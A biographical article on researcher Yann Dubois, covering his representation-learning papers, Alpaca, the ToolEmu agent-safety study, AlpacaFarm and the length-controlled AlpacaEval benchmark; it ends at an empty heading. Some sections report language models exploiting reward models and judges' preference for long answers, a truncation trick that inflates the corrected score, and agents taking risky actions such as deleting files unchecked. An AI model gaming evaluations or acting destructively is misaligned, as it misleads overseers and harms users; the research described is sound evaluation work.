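# Yann Dubois: from Stanford research on evaluating language models to OpenAI

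## Who is Yann Dubois, and what did he do before Stanford?

Yann Dubois is a Swiss machine-learning researcher who works on turning raw language models into useful ones and on measuring whether that has succeeded. At Stanford University he co-wrote Alpaca, an early open model that follows instructions, and led a correction to AlpacaEval, an automatic test of such models. People who train language models use test scores to choose between versions, so a flaw in the scoring can end up in the model. By May 2026 he was co-leading a team at OpenAI called Post-training Frontiers. In an interview transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, he explains that the team chooses the improvements that go into a final training run and then carries out the run.

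A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of text, which lets it write answers. Its developers begin with pre-training, the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. The pre-trained model continues documents well but answers questions unreliably. Later stages, called post-training, turn it into a useful assistant, mainly through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This method does not require anyone to write good answers, only a way to recognize them.

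Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a scoring rule. Arithmetic is easy to score, but a letter of condolence is hard because many different answers are good. Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a large language model that scores or compares other models' answers. These judges have biases, and much of Dubois's later work deals with one of them, a preference for long answers.

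### From biomedical engineering to language

According to his CV, Dubois studied for a bachelor's degree in biomedical engineering from 2014 to 2017 at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. He spent part of 2016 at the Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics, where he wrote a ranking algorithm to analyze mutations in 183 infants with sepsis. He spent his last year, from September 2016 to May 2017, on exchange at the University of British Columbia in Canada. There he came across word2vec, an algorithm that assigns each word a point in space so that words of similar meaning lie close together, and it made him want to work on language. Before doing so, he stayed in Canada until October 2017 for a job on heating, in which he predicted how many people were in a room from the number of devices on its WiFi.

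In 2017, Dubois "mistakenly thought English NLP was basically solved" (NLP is natural language processing), he recalls in The Transcript Desk's transcript, so he looked for languages with little data. That same year, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. From October 2017 to April 2018, Dubois worked in Singapore for Grab, then best known for ride-hailing, where he classified reviews from the company's 40 million users in Thai, Vietnamese, Khmer, Burmese and Bahasa. He remained interested in scarce data after leaving Grab. *Yann Dubois*, a profile from Knight-Hennessy Scholars, the Stanford scholarship program that later funded him, describes his research as making AI effective and robust where data and resources are short.

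He then did research at the University of Amsterdam from May to October 2018 and took an MPhil in machine learning at Cambridge from October 2018 to August 2019. He spent a year as an AI resident at Facebook AI Research from September 2019, and was a researcher at the Vector Institute in Toronto from November 2020 to August 2021. His work at each place led to at least one paper.

### Sequences longer than any in training

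In Amsterdam, Dubois led a project on a weakness of neural networks, which may handle short sequences perfectly but fail on slightly longer ones. In *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences*, Dubois, Hupkes and colleagues (2019) attributed much of this failure to attention, the mechanism by which a network, at each step of its output, gives every position in the input a weight and reads off the weighted sum. Most attention sets the weights by content, comparing the network's current state with what is at each position. A network can use content attention to find the next word in the input, but only by keeping a sort of counter in its internal numbers. On a longer input, the counter reaches values that never occurred in training.

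Their alternative computes the position directly. It rescales the input so that the first of its *n* words sits at 0 and the last at 1. At each step the network outputs the center and width of a bell curve, and the height of the curve at each word gives the word's weight. The center is a weighted sum of the average position at the previous step, the step size 1/(*n* − 1), and the constant 1. To move one word along, the network keeps the previous average position, adds one step and leaves out the constant. To jump to the end, it uses the constant alone. This construction is designed to keep the center between 0 and 1 however long the input is. A learned weight blends this location attention with ordinary attention.

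The artificial test used six random lookup tables, each of which converts one three-bit string into another. The network had to apply a chain of tables in order and write out every intermediate result. Training examples chained up to four tables, and the longer tests chained five to nine. At the lengths used in training, the new model and the best competing model both got every sequence right. With three extra tables, the competing model got none right. Location attention did far better, and its output was correct as far as it went but often stopped too soon, apparently because the network had learned from training how long an answer usually is. On harder variants, with the tables in reverse order or decoy tables at the start, the blended version still outperformed the competing models but got no more than 40% of sequences right with one extra table and 5% with two.

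Dubois and colleagues tested the competing attention formulas, including the transformer's, inside a small recurrent network (one that reads its input word by word), so the collapse to 0% is weak evidence about full transformers. They published the work in July 2020 at ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics; his CV lists 2019, the year of the preprint. *Monotonic Location Attention for Length Generalization* (2023) extended their mechanism to harder diagnostic tasks. It also reported near-perfect results on forward and reversed lookup tables with a simpler method based on relative positions.

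### Predictions that move with the data

At Cambridge, he worked on a different kind of generalization. Suppose scattered gauges have measured a day's rainfall, and you want to predict the rainfall at a place between them and know how uncertain that prediction is. A neural process is a network that takes in the whole set of measurements and returns a probability distribution for any other point. Training on many such sets lets it handle a new one immediately. If every gauge moves ten kilometers east, the predictions should too, but earlier neural processes had no built-in guarantee of this. This property is called translation equivariance, and Gordon, Bruinsma and colleagues (2019) found a way to build it in, which they described in *Convolutional Conditional Neural Processes*.

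The older models squeezed the measurements into a fixed list of numbers, and nobody can shift a list of numbers ten kilometers. Gordon and colleagues turn the measurements (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) into a function over space:

E(*x*) = Σᵢ (1, *y*ᵢ) · ψ(*x* − *x*ᵢ)

Here ψ is a smooth bump, so each measurement adds a bump at its own location. The component that comes from the 1 marks where measurements exist, so the network can distinguish a gauge that read zero from a place with no gauge. A convolutional network, which applies the same operation everywhere, then converts E into predictions. They also proved a converse. Under mild conditions, every continuous rule can take this form if it ignores the order of the measurements and if shifting the measurements shifts its predictions by the same amount.

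According to the paper's appendix on contributions, Dubois proposed dividing the data component by the component that records density, so that the output reflects the measured values more than the number of measurements. He also rebuilt the code for images and ran all the image experiments. In one of these, models trained on single, centered handwritten digits had to complete pictures with two digits in arbitrary places. The convolutional model reached a log-likelihood of 1.18 (higher is better), against −0.83 for an attention-based model with more than three times as many parameters. A larger convolutional model reached only 0.86, probably because its wider field of view included the edge of the picture, from which it could learn that digits belong in the middle. The normalization Dubois proposed made almost no difference on images but helped with irregularly spaced data.

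This model predicts every point separately, so a map drawn at random from its predictions looks like noise. In *Meta-Learning Stationary Stochastic Process Prediction with Convolutional Neural Processes* (2020), Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues had the first network produce a random function and passed it through a second network, which ties neighboring points together. They trained the model on daily rainfall in central Europe and tested it on regions to the west, east and south. In all three, it gave the true values a higher likelihood than a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, did, but its typical error was smaller only in the south. Dubois was the fourth of six authors on this paper and the fifth of six on the first. ML Anthology's list of his publications, *Dubois, Yann*, places this paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020 and the first at another, ICLR, the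 same year. The CV again dates the ICLR paper to 2019. *Convolutional Conditional Neural Processes* (2024), a book-length treatment with the same title as the first paper, extends the approach to brain recordings and local climate prediction.

### What a representation should keep

The work that Dubois led at Facebook and in Toronto was more theoretical. A representation is the list of numbers into which a model turns an input such as an image, for use in later tasks. Under the classical approach, the information bottleneck, a representation should keep as much information as possible about the label (cat or dog, say) and as little as possible about everything else in the input. In *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020) object that this measure of information doesn't account for whether a particular classifier can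 use it. A representation scrambled in a reversible way contains the same information, but a simple classifier that could read the original may get nothing from the scrambled version.

They set the problem up as a game. Alice chooses a task and a family of classifiers, V, for instance all linear ones. Bob, knowing her choice, supplies the representation. Alice then picks any classifier in V that fits her limited training data best, and Bob wants her to do well on new data whichever one she picks. His representation has to meet two demands:

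- Some classifier in V can predict the labels from it as well as any representation would allow ("V-sufficiency").
- No classifier in V can tell apart two examples that have the same label ("V-minimality").

The second demand is meant to prevent memorization, which happens when a classifier treats the cats in its training set differently from other cats. If nothing in V can distinguish one cat from another, Alice cannot pick a classifier that does this, so whatever works in training also works in the test. Dubois and colleagues prove that when the input fully determines the label and both demands hold exactly, every classifier Alice might pick reaches the best achievable test loss. In practice, they attach a few extra classifiers to the network and train them to predict arbitrary labels within each class, while training the representation to make those classifiers fail. A coefficient β sets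 the weight of this goal relative to predicting the true labels.

When Dubois and colleagues deliberately chose classifiers that fit the training data but did badly on the test data, their method gave a loss of 1.41, compared with 1.90 for dropout, a common remedy for memorization, and 10.23 with no safeguard. They also measured V-minimality in 562 trained image networks, and it tracked the gap between training and test accuracy better than four earlier measures run on the same networks (rank correlation 0.47, against 0.39 for the best of the four). The first comparison somewhat favors the method because the set-up stays close to the theory. In ordinary image classification, the method did a little worse than dropout. The theorem also does not cover representations that meet the second demand only approximately, which in practice means all of them. They presented the paper as a spotlight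 talk at NeurIPS in December 2020.

At the Vector Institute Dubois took a related idea to data storage. Formats such as JPEG keep what the human eye notices, but algorithms are the only readers of much of the data that people now collect. Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021), in *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, work out how many bits one has to keep if all that matters is the performance of later prediction tasks. Nobody can list those tasks in advance, so they describe them by what leaves the answers unchanged: a dog is still a dog after cropping or a change of brightness. Let M(X) be a label that two inputs share exactly when they are equivalent in this sense. Then the minimum number of bits is

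Rate(δ) = H[M(X)] − δ

where H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to record something, and δ is the loss in prediction that one will tolerate. Take *n* tosses of a fair coin. Recording them all costs *n* bits, but if the order never matters the number of heads is enough, and that costs only about log *n*. Where the earlier paper tied the representation to a family of classifiers, this one ties it to a family of tasks and assumes the best possible predictor.

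In the main experiment, they trained a small compressor on the representations produced by CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match 400 million images with their captions. They left CLIP itself unchanged. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the compressed version took up 1,104 times fewer bits than the JPEG files. A classifier using it was right 76.3% of the time, against 76.1% for a comparison model given the uncompressed images. Most of the saving came from CLIP, whose raw representation is already about 98 times smaller than the JPEG. The new compressor shrank it by a further factor of 11. On seven other datasets, the compressed versions were 7 to 150 times smaller than the JPEGs, with the smallest savings on tiny images, whose JPEG files contain little excess data. On tissue scans, accuracy was almost two points lower than the comparison model's.

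Whatever the compressor discards cannot be recovered. Dubois and colleagues point out that a file that keeps only what a caption would convey may be useless to someone who later wants to trace the outline of each object, and they suggest keeping one original and compressing the copies. In an earlier workshop version, they reported savings of around 60% on simple datasets such as handwritten digits. The full paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2021.

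Sources differ on when Dubois became a Stanford student. His CV dates the start of his PhD to September 2020, before his Toronto post began, but Knight-Hennessy Scholars place him in their 2021 cohort. In the paper's June 2021 preprint, he gave the Vector Institute as his only affiliation. This fits the later date better, but he may have enrolled in 2020 and worked in Toronto during his first year.

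## What did he work on at Stanford, and with whom?

Dubois had two advisers at Stanford, Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto. Liang directs the Center for Research on Foundation Models and works on making language models more accessible and on benchmarking them rigorously, according to *Percy Liang*, a profile from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Hashimoto takes a statistical approach to understanding and improving language models, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Tatsunori B. Hashimoto*. But Dubois's first papers with them were about images and continued his earlier work on what information a representation should keep.

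### Learning from unlabeled pictures

Labeling photographs is expensive, so researchers use self-supervised learning to learn from unlabeled ones, which cost almost nothing. They train a network called an encoder to represent data by solving a task built from the data itself. One common task is to crop and recolor a photograph in two different ways and train the encoder to give both versions similar representations. To measure the encoder's quality, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, on its representations and test the probe's accuracy. By 2022 they had many self-supervised methods but no clear account of how the methods were related or how to improve them.

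Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations*, started by asking what a perfect representation would look like. As in the compression paper, they treated two pictures as equivalent if they differ only in ways, such as cropping, that leave the right answer unchanged. Suppose that all pictures fall into *K* groups of equivalents. They proved that a representation is ideal for linear probes, whatever the task and however few the labels, exactly when it meets three conditions:

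- A linear classifier can tell from the representation which group a picture belongs to.
- Equivalent pictures have the same representation.
- The representations span at least *K* − 1 dimensions.

The last condition is the least obvious. If cats, dogs, lemons and oranges sit at the four corners of a square, in that order, a straight line can separate the animals from the fruit, but not cats and lemons from dogs and oranges, because each pair sits at opposite corners. In three dimensions, the four categories can sit at the corners of a triangular pyramid, and a flat plane can divide them into any two groups.

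For an ideal representation, the expected error in the worst case after *n* labeled examples is

(1 − 1/*K*)ⁿ

The probe needs only one labeled member of a group to get the whole group right, so it makes errors only on groups it has never seen. With 100 labels, the formula gives an error of 37% if there are 100 groups and 13% if there are 50. It therefore helps to alter the training pictures as drastically as possible without changing what they show.

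Dubois and his co-authors used the theory to modify existing methods and to design a new one, DISSL. In DISSL, a "teacher" part of the network sorts pictures into groups, and a "student" part learns to predict the group through a linear layer, the same way a probe will later use the representation. On ImageNet, a linear probe on DISSL's representation reached 68.9% accuracy, against 64.6% for SwAV, an established method that also sorts pictures into clusters. Some of that lead may come from DISSL's larger representation, which they had expanded from 2,048 numbers to 8,192. When both methods used SwAV's cropping scheme and trained four times as long, the gap shrank to half a point (74.0% against 73.5%). The theory also assumes unlimited unlabeled data and treats every task that respects the groups as equally important, including many that nobody would care about.

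### Where a model's errors come from

At the time, researchers usually judged a self-supervised model by a single number, the accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet. That is enough to rank models but gives little idea of why one is better. Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, split the error behind that number into four parts:

- Approximation error would remain even if one trained the best possible encoder and probe of a given design directly on the task, with unlimited data.
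- Usability error comes from learning the representation without labels, which may leave information in a form that a linear probe cannot use.
- Probe generalization error arises because the probe learns from a limited number of labeled examples.
- Encoder generalization error arises because the encoder, too, learned from a limited number of pictures.

Each part is the difference in error between one setting and a slightly more realistic one, so the four add up exactly to the total. Measuring them directly would require pre-training many more encoders, which would take far too much computation. Dubois and his co-authors instead kept the same encoder and changed the pictures on which they trained and tested the probe. They began with the training error of an ordinary supervised network of the same design, which estimates the approximation error. They then measured the probe's error on its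 own training pictures, on pictures that the encoder had seen but the probe had not, and on pictures new to both. The increase at each step estimates the next part in the list.

They applied this to 169 models spanning seven years, 28 training objectives and 20 architectures, and recorded 30 design choices. Usability error was the largest part at first, but it fell steadily between 2016 and 2019, and probe generalization error then became the largest. Encoder generalization error stayed small, which surprised them because the encoder is far more complex than a linear probe and had learned from the same pictures.

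The decomposition also showed that the models' ranking depends on how many labels the probe can use. One large SwAV model scored 76% when its probe could use every ImageNet label, two points more than a model called MSN. With only three labeled pictures per class, SwAV scored 37% and MSN 63%. Dubois and his co-authors sorted the models into five categories based on their design, and in every category the best model with all the labels was different from the best with three per class.

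Some findings complicate the advice of the 2022 paper. Larger representations lowered usability error, as the theory had suggested, but raised probe generalization error, so they help when labels are plentiful and hurt when labels are few. For one trained network, using a representation of 384 numbers instead of 1,536 raised accuracy from 49.6% to 57.9% with three labels per class and lowered it by only 0.3 points with all the labels. Among clustering methods, the family that includes DISSL, the choice of training objective changed the overall error by at most one percentage point, so inventing another such objective, as Dubois had done a year earlier, seems to help little.

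Dubois and his co-authors had trained only 14 of the 169 models themselves and the rest already existed, so they warn of selection bias and draw no causal conclusions. Their estimates also require the probe's training pictures to be among those the encoder was trained on, which rules out many practical uses. As a check, they fitted a simple formula to the estimated errors, and it predicted accuracy well for amounts of labeled data left out of the fit (R² of 0.94, where 1 is perfect). The work earned an oral presentation at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, according to Dubois's list of publications. It predates his benchmarks for language models, so he was already interested in evaluation when he began them.

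### Alpaca

In early 2023, academics who wanted to study models like ChatGPT had no easily accessible model that came close to the strongest instruction-following models, which belonged to companies. That March, a Stanford group released a cheap substitute, described in the blog post *Alpaca*. Its equal first authors were five students, Rohan Taori, Ishaan Gulrajani, Tianyi Zhang, Dubois and Xuechen Li, and its faculty authors were Carlos Guestrin, Liang and Hashimoto. Taori had already worked with Dubois and both advisers on *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, a study of whether captions help image models learn better representations.

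The group needed a good pre-trained model and a good set of example answers. Meta had just released LLaMA, which supplied the first. For the second, they adapted a published method called self-instruct, in which a strong language model writes the training data for a weaker one:

1. They took 175 instructions with answers, all written by people, from the self-instruct project.
2. They showed samples of these to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and asked it to write more in the same style. This produced 52,000 distinct instructions with answers and cost less than $500.
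3. They fine-tuned the version of LLaMA with 7 billion parameters to imitate those answers. The first run took three hours on eight A100 processors, at a cost of less than $100 on most cloud services.

To test the result, the five students compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model wrote which. They used the self-instruct project's test instructions, which include writing emails and social media posts. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

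That score surprised the group, but it is weak evidence that the two models were equally good. With 179 independent verdicts, Alpaca's true win rate could have been anywhere from about 43% to 58%. The people who built the model also judged the answers, and each test was a single instruction and answer. The seed examples and the test instructions came from the same project, which probably helped Alpaca. Taori and colleagues called the evaluation preliminary and acknowledged that it might be limited in scale and diversity.

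They also published Alpaca's failures. It named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though the city had lost that status in 1974. It often invented facts, even compared with text-davinci-003, and could produce toxic or stereotyped text and, when asked, well-written misinformation.

The group released the data and the training recipe, and said it intended to release the trained model once it had guidance from Meta. It conceded that showing how easily such a model could be made would help people with bad intentions, but argued that the same knowledge might prompt quick defensive work and that academics needed a common model and dataset for controlled experiments. It judged that the benefits outweighed the risks, and that releasing the data, code and model would add little risk once such a simple recipe was public. Others could soon repeat the work. Within days, the blogger Simon Willison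 (2023) pointed readers to step-by-step instructions for recreating Alpaca on rented processors. This supports the group's claim that the later releases would add little risk more than it supports the decision to publish the recipe in the first place.

The group barred commercial use of Alpaca, partly because of LLaMA's license and partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its output to develop competing models. It also considered Alpaca's safety measures inadequate for general use. A public demo had a filter for harmful content and a hidden statistical watermark in its answers, but the group acknowledged that neither would apply to copies people trained themselves. It later closed the demo, citing hosting costs and the filter's shortcomings, and said the demo had mostly achieved its aim of making the research accessible.

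In the 2026 interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk, Dubois describes Alpaca as a test of an idea he no longer holds. He recalls reading, when ChatGPT came out, that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, and thinking he could get the same results through imitation alone. Taori describes the project's purpose differently in The Sequence's *Rohan Taori on Stanford's Alpaca, Alpaca Farm and the Future of LLMs*, an interview from his time as a doctoral student. He calls Alpaca "a happy surprise" on the way to AlpacaFarm, a larger project on learning from human feedback. Such learning starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, and Alpaca was that model. Taori's account is closer to the events, but both can be true, since the researchers may have had different hopes for the same experiment. Alpaca's near tie with text-davinci-003 on short instructions could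 not show that imitation was enough to match ChatGPT.

### Looking for dangerous mistakes in a simulated world

Dubois's most direct work on safety is *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*, whose framework is known as ToolEmu. An agent is a language model that can operate tools such as a bank account or a computer's command line, so it can do damage directly, while a chatbot that gets a fact wrong misleads its reader. ML Anthology lists Yangjun Ruan first and Dubois seventh among the paper's nine authors, and Hashimoto was last. Ruan and another co-author, Chris Maddison, had worked with Dubois before on representations that hold up when the data changes. The paper was a spotlight presentation at ICLR in 2024.

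ToolEmu replaces real tools with a second language model, which makes up what each tool would have returned, so a mistaken transfer moves no money. This emulator can also steer the simulation towards situations where the agent is likely to fail. The test set has 144 cases covering 36 toolkits, 311 tools and nine kinds of risk, including loss of money and breach of privacy. According to *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), a later study that used the framework, the user in these cases means no harm but leaves out something important. For example, someone with a nearly full disk asks for help freeing up space, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter.

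*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up that shares three authors with ToolEmu. The researchers ran several agents on the test cases, and a language model acting as safety evaluator found risky actions in 524 of the 934 runs. This rate is high, but the cases were designed to provoke failure, and the count depends on the evaluating model's judgment. After removing near-duplicates and filtering by hand, the researchers kept 328 risky runs and used them to test whether agents fail because they don't know the actions are risky.

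The agents mostly knew which actions were risky. When given a short description of the risky action, every model recognized the danger more than 98% of the time. When shown the full record of the run, the models recognized it 78.2% of the time on average. But when placed in the same situation just before the mistake, they acted safely only 13.3% of the time. Tang and colleagues had picked situations in which some agent had already gone wrong, so the last figure is not an ordinary success rate. They could still use the models' ability to recognize risks to make them act more safely. When a second copy of the same model checked a simplified description of each proposed action, GPT-4o's rate of safe behavior rose from 9.1% to 72.3%.

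Dubois also co-wrote two papers that appeared in 2025. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* describes a language-model layer that keeps learning as it processes text, and *Apollo* examines how models understand video.

### The CS229 lecture

In summer 2024, Dubois gave a guest lecture on building large language models in CS229, Stanford's machine-learning course. Stanford's speaker note, reposted in *Building Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Kim, 2024), describes him as a fourth-year PhD student. He started in 2021, so he had probably finished only three years, and the note seems to count the year about to begin. The video went online on August 27, 2024, and had about 2 million views by May 2026, according to an outside summary, *Stanford CS229 — Building Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2026).

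He skipped the transformer almost entirely. He told the class that academics, himself included, had spent too much time on architectures and training algorithms, when data, evaluation and computing systems mattered more in practice. Coconote's automatic transcript, *Understanding Large Language Models (LLMs)*, records this argument but contains many misheard words. He explained that performance improves predictably with more computing power and data, so developers can compare designs on small models and extrapolate before training a large one. He said small changes to an architecture have little effect on that trend, but better data helps a lot.

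He then estimated the cost of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, which comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or 26 million processor-hours. Pricing each processor-hour at $2 and adding salaries for an assumed team of 50, he arrived at around $75 million, give or take $10 million. He also warned the class that a model's score can depend on how it is tested. One early LLaMA model scored 63.7% on a standard set of multiple-choice questions under one testing procedure and 48.8% under another.

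On post-training, he retold the Alpaca story and explained why imitation needs so few examples. A pre-trained model has already learned to write like every kind of person on the internet, and fine-tuning mainly trains it to write like one kind. But imitation also limits a model to what its human teachers can write, and people can often recognize a better book than they could produce. Dubois also described a hypothesis, proposed by others, that imitation may teach a model to make things up. If a person writes an accurate answer about monopsony (a market dominated by one buyer) and cites a real book that wasn't in the model's pre-training data, the model may simply learn to add a plausible reference.

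By then he accepted that training on human preferences improved on imitation, but he still called reinforcement learning "such a mess" in practice. He favored direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler method from Stanford. DPO uses pairs of answers that people have compared and adjusts the model to make the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, without a separate scoring model. He told the class that it performed about as well as the reinforcement-learning method behind ChatGPT and had become the standard in open-source work.

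Two years later, he had changed his mind about reinforcement learning. In the 2026 interview, he says he was one of many researchers who had dismissed it as too finicky, and that it began to work once pre-trained models were large enough to already know a great deal about the world. When a model sometimes finds the right answer unaided, the method can reward it for doing so. He notes that by then open-source developers had largely moved from DPO to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples many answers to the same question and reinforces the correct ones.

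## How did he use language models as judges, and how did he correct their preference for long answers?

By the time of the CS229 lecture, Dubois had worked for more than a year on reducing the cost of collecting human preferences, which was an obstacle to training on them. With the group that had made Alpaca, he replaced most of the human raters with LLM judges, first to compare training methods and then to run a public benchmark. Like the human raters, the judges favored long answers, and this began to distort the benchmark's ranking.

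### Simulating the people

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed using simulated feedback to compare methods of learning from human feedback, and using people only for the best method. In the NeurIPS conference version, they estimate that an experiment costs $3,150 and takes days with human feedback, compared with $70 and a few hours with simulated feedback.

Dubois and his colleagues built 13 judges from three OpenAI models (GPT-4, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003), using different prompts and examples. One prompt told the model to prefer long answers and another told it to prefer short ones. Each judge read an instruction and two answers, then picked the better answer. The answers appeared in random order because judges tend to favor whichever comes first. The pool of judges agreed with the majority of three human raters 65% of the time, while a further human rater agreed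 with that majority 66% of the time. Guessing would give 50% agreement, so 66% is low enough to show that people often disagree about such answers. A thousand comparisons cost $12 with the models and $300 with people.

A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people slightly more often, 68% of the time, but it simulated them less well because it was too consistent. Developers usually train a reward model to imitate the judge's choices, and then train the language model to score well with the reward model. If they train the language model for too long, it learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and its win rate with real judges falls after rising at first. Dubois and colleagues saw this fall with human feedback but not with the single GPT-4 judge, which would have misled researchers into training for too long. The fall reappeared when they used the pool and flipped a quarter of its verdicts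 at random. This also halved the cost, because flipping a quarter of the verdicts has the same effect as replacing half of them with coin tosses, which need no judge.

They tried the methods on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and measured win rates against text-davinci-003, with people as the final judges. Supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 examples raised the win rate from 7% to 44%, and using all 52,000 Alpaca examples did not raise it further. PPO, the reinforcement-learning method behind ChatGPT, raised it to 55%. Generating 1,024 answers and keeping the one the reward model scored highest gave 51%. DPO, which Dubois later recommended to the CS229 class, tied with PPO in simulation, but the group did not test it with people.

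The simulated and human rankings had a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means the same order. It was that high partly because the list included models as far apart as LLaMA without fine-tuning and GPT-4, which are easy to rank. Among the models the group had trained itself, the correlation was 0.94.

Some of PPO's gain may have come from length. Answers averaged 278 characters before reinforcement learning on human feedback and roughly 500 to 680 afterwards, depending on how long the training ran. When asked "Who made Berlin?", the earlier model credited the German people in one sentence, while the later one wrote a paragraph of history that wrongly called Otto von Bismarck the city's mayor. Dubois and colleagues could not tell whether training had made the answers any more accurate. People preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and the simulated judges 64%, and the researchers counted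 this match as a success of the simulation.

### AlpacaEval and its leaderboard

The group soon turned the simulator's testing half into a separate benchmark. *AlpacaEval* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a quick substitute for human evaluation during development. Dubois was the third of the paper's eight authors and later handled requests to verify the top entries. The benchmark's 805 instructions come from five public collections, which the group had combined to resemble what visitors typed into the Alpaca demo. The model under test answers each instruction, and a GPT-4-based judge compares the answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The win rate is the judge's average preference for the tested model over all the instructions, so a model that matched the baseline would score 50%.

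AlpacaEval first used text-davinci-003 as its baseline. In January 2024, version 2.0 made GPT-4 Turbo both the baseline and the judge, and replaced the judge's yes-or-no verdict with a probability. A run took about three minutes and cost less than $10.

The group controlled for the order of the answers from the beginning but not for their length, because people also preferred longer answers. When one answer was clearly longer, the original GPT-4 judge chose it 68% of the time and people chose it 64% of the time. A rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the human majority in 62.2% of cases, compared with 65.7% for a single human rater and 69.2% for the GPT-4 judge. Removing the bias could therefore have made the judge's choices less like people's. However, Li and colleagues suspected that the way they had collected the human ratings was to blame, since their crowd workers often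 put style above factual accuracy. Length alone also did not explain how closely the judge matched people, since its ranking of nine models had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking, compared with 0.27 for the longest-answer rule.

An early version of Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* carried a warning that the judges might favor longer outputs. As developers submitted more than 100 models, longer answers became a way to rank higher. In March 2024, an open model called Snorkel-Mistral had a win rate of 34.9%, against 15.8% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and its answers were more than twice as long. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, concluded that AI systems could exploit the judge's biases in ways that would probably not have worked on people. Developers may not have lengthened their answers on purpose, since AlpacaFarm had already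 shown that training on preferences makes answers longer without anyone asking for it.

### Rating answers one at a time

Dubois also co-authored a benchmark that avoids head-to-head comparison. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2024) point out in *HELM Instruct* that a win rate shows which of two models is better but not whether either is good. They also object to judging quality with a single question. For example, a two-sentence answer and a long list of steps for getting the smell out of gym shoes each have merits, and a vote for one doesn't show why the judge preferred it. Their judges instead scored each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness.

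They compared two groups of crowd workers with two LLM judges. GPT-4's scores for single answers correlated with those of the two human groups at 0.66 and 0.56. Averaging the scores over each set of instructions raised the correlations to 0.85 and 0.90, so GPT-4 was much more reliable at judging models than single answers. Both LLM judges were harsher than people on conciseness. The length bias may therefore depend partly on what the judge is asked, because a judge that picks the longer of two answers may still mark long answers down when asked directly about conciseness. But developers choosing between two versions of a model usually want a single number, which AlpacaEval gave them.

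### Taking length out of the score

Galambosi, an independent researcher, had proposed his own length adjustment on AlpacaEval's GitHub page before he joined Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto on the paper. The four asked what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for predicting probabilities, to the judge's past preferences. For an evaluated model *m*, a baseline *b* and an instruction *x*, the predicted probability that the judge prefers *m* is

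P = logistic( [θ(*m*) − θ(*b*)] + φ · tanh(Δ/σ) + [ψ(*m*) − ψ(*b*)] · γ(*x*) )

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50% and larger numbers giving higher probabilities. Its input has three parts:

- The model term, θ(*m*) − θ(*b*), represents the general difference in quality between the two models.
- The length term depends on Δ, the length of the model's answer minus that of the baseline's, divided by σ, the standard deviation of this difference. The tanh function levels off for large values, so a very long answer gains little over a fairly long one. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length sways the judge when it compares these two models.
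- The instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others for the baseline. γ(*x*) is that difficulty, and the ψ values describe how much it affects each model.

To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability for every instruction and take the average.

In an invented example, the model term is −0.2, the length coefficient is 0.8, the instruction term is 0, and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the input is −0.2 + 0.8 × 0.76, or about 0.41, and the predicted win rate is about 60%. Without the length term, the input is −0.2 and the win rate is about 45%, so the model seemed to beat the baseline only because it wrote more.

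The formula keeps two properties that make a win rate easy to read. A model compared with itself scores 50%, because every difference in the formula is zero. Swapping the two models changes the sign of each term, and since logistic(−*z*) = 1 − logistic(*z*), a score of 60% for one model still means 40% for the other. Dividing the win rate by length would generally break both. Dubois and colleagues estimated the difficulty of the instructions once, across all models, and fitted the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the older scores.

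The correction created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut a model's bad answers down to a few characters and leave the good ones at full length. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the corrected one was 25.9%. They then added regularization, a penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression would explain poor results through the model term first and use length only for what remained. The penalty reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still above the raw rate, and had almost no effect on ordinary models.

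### What the correction achieved

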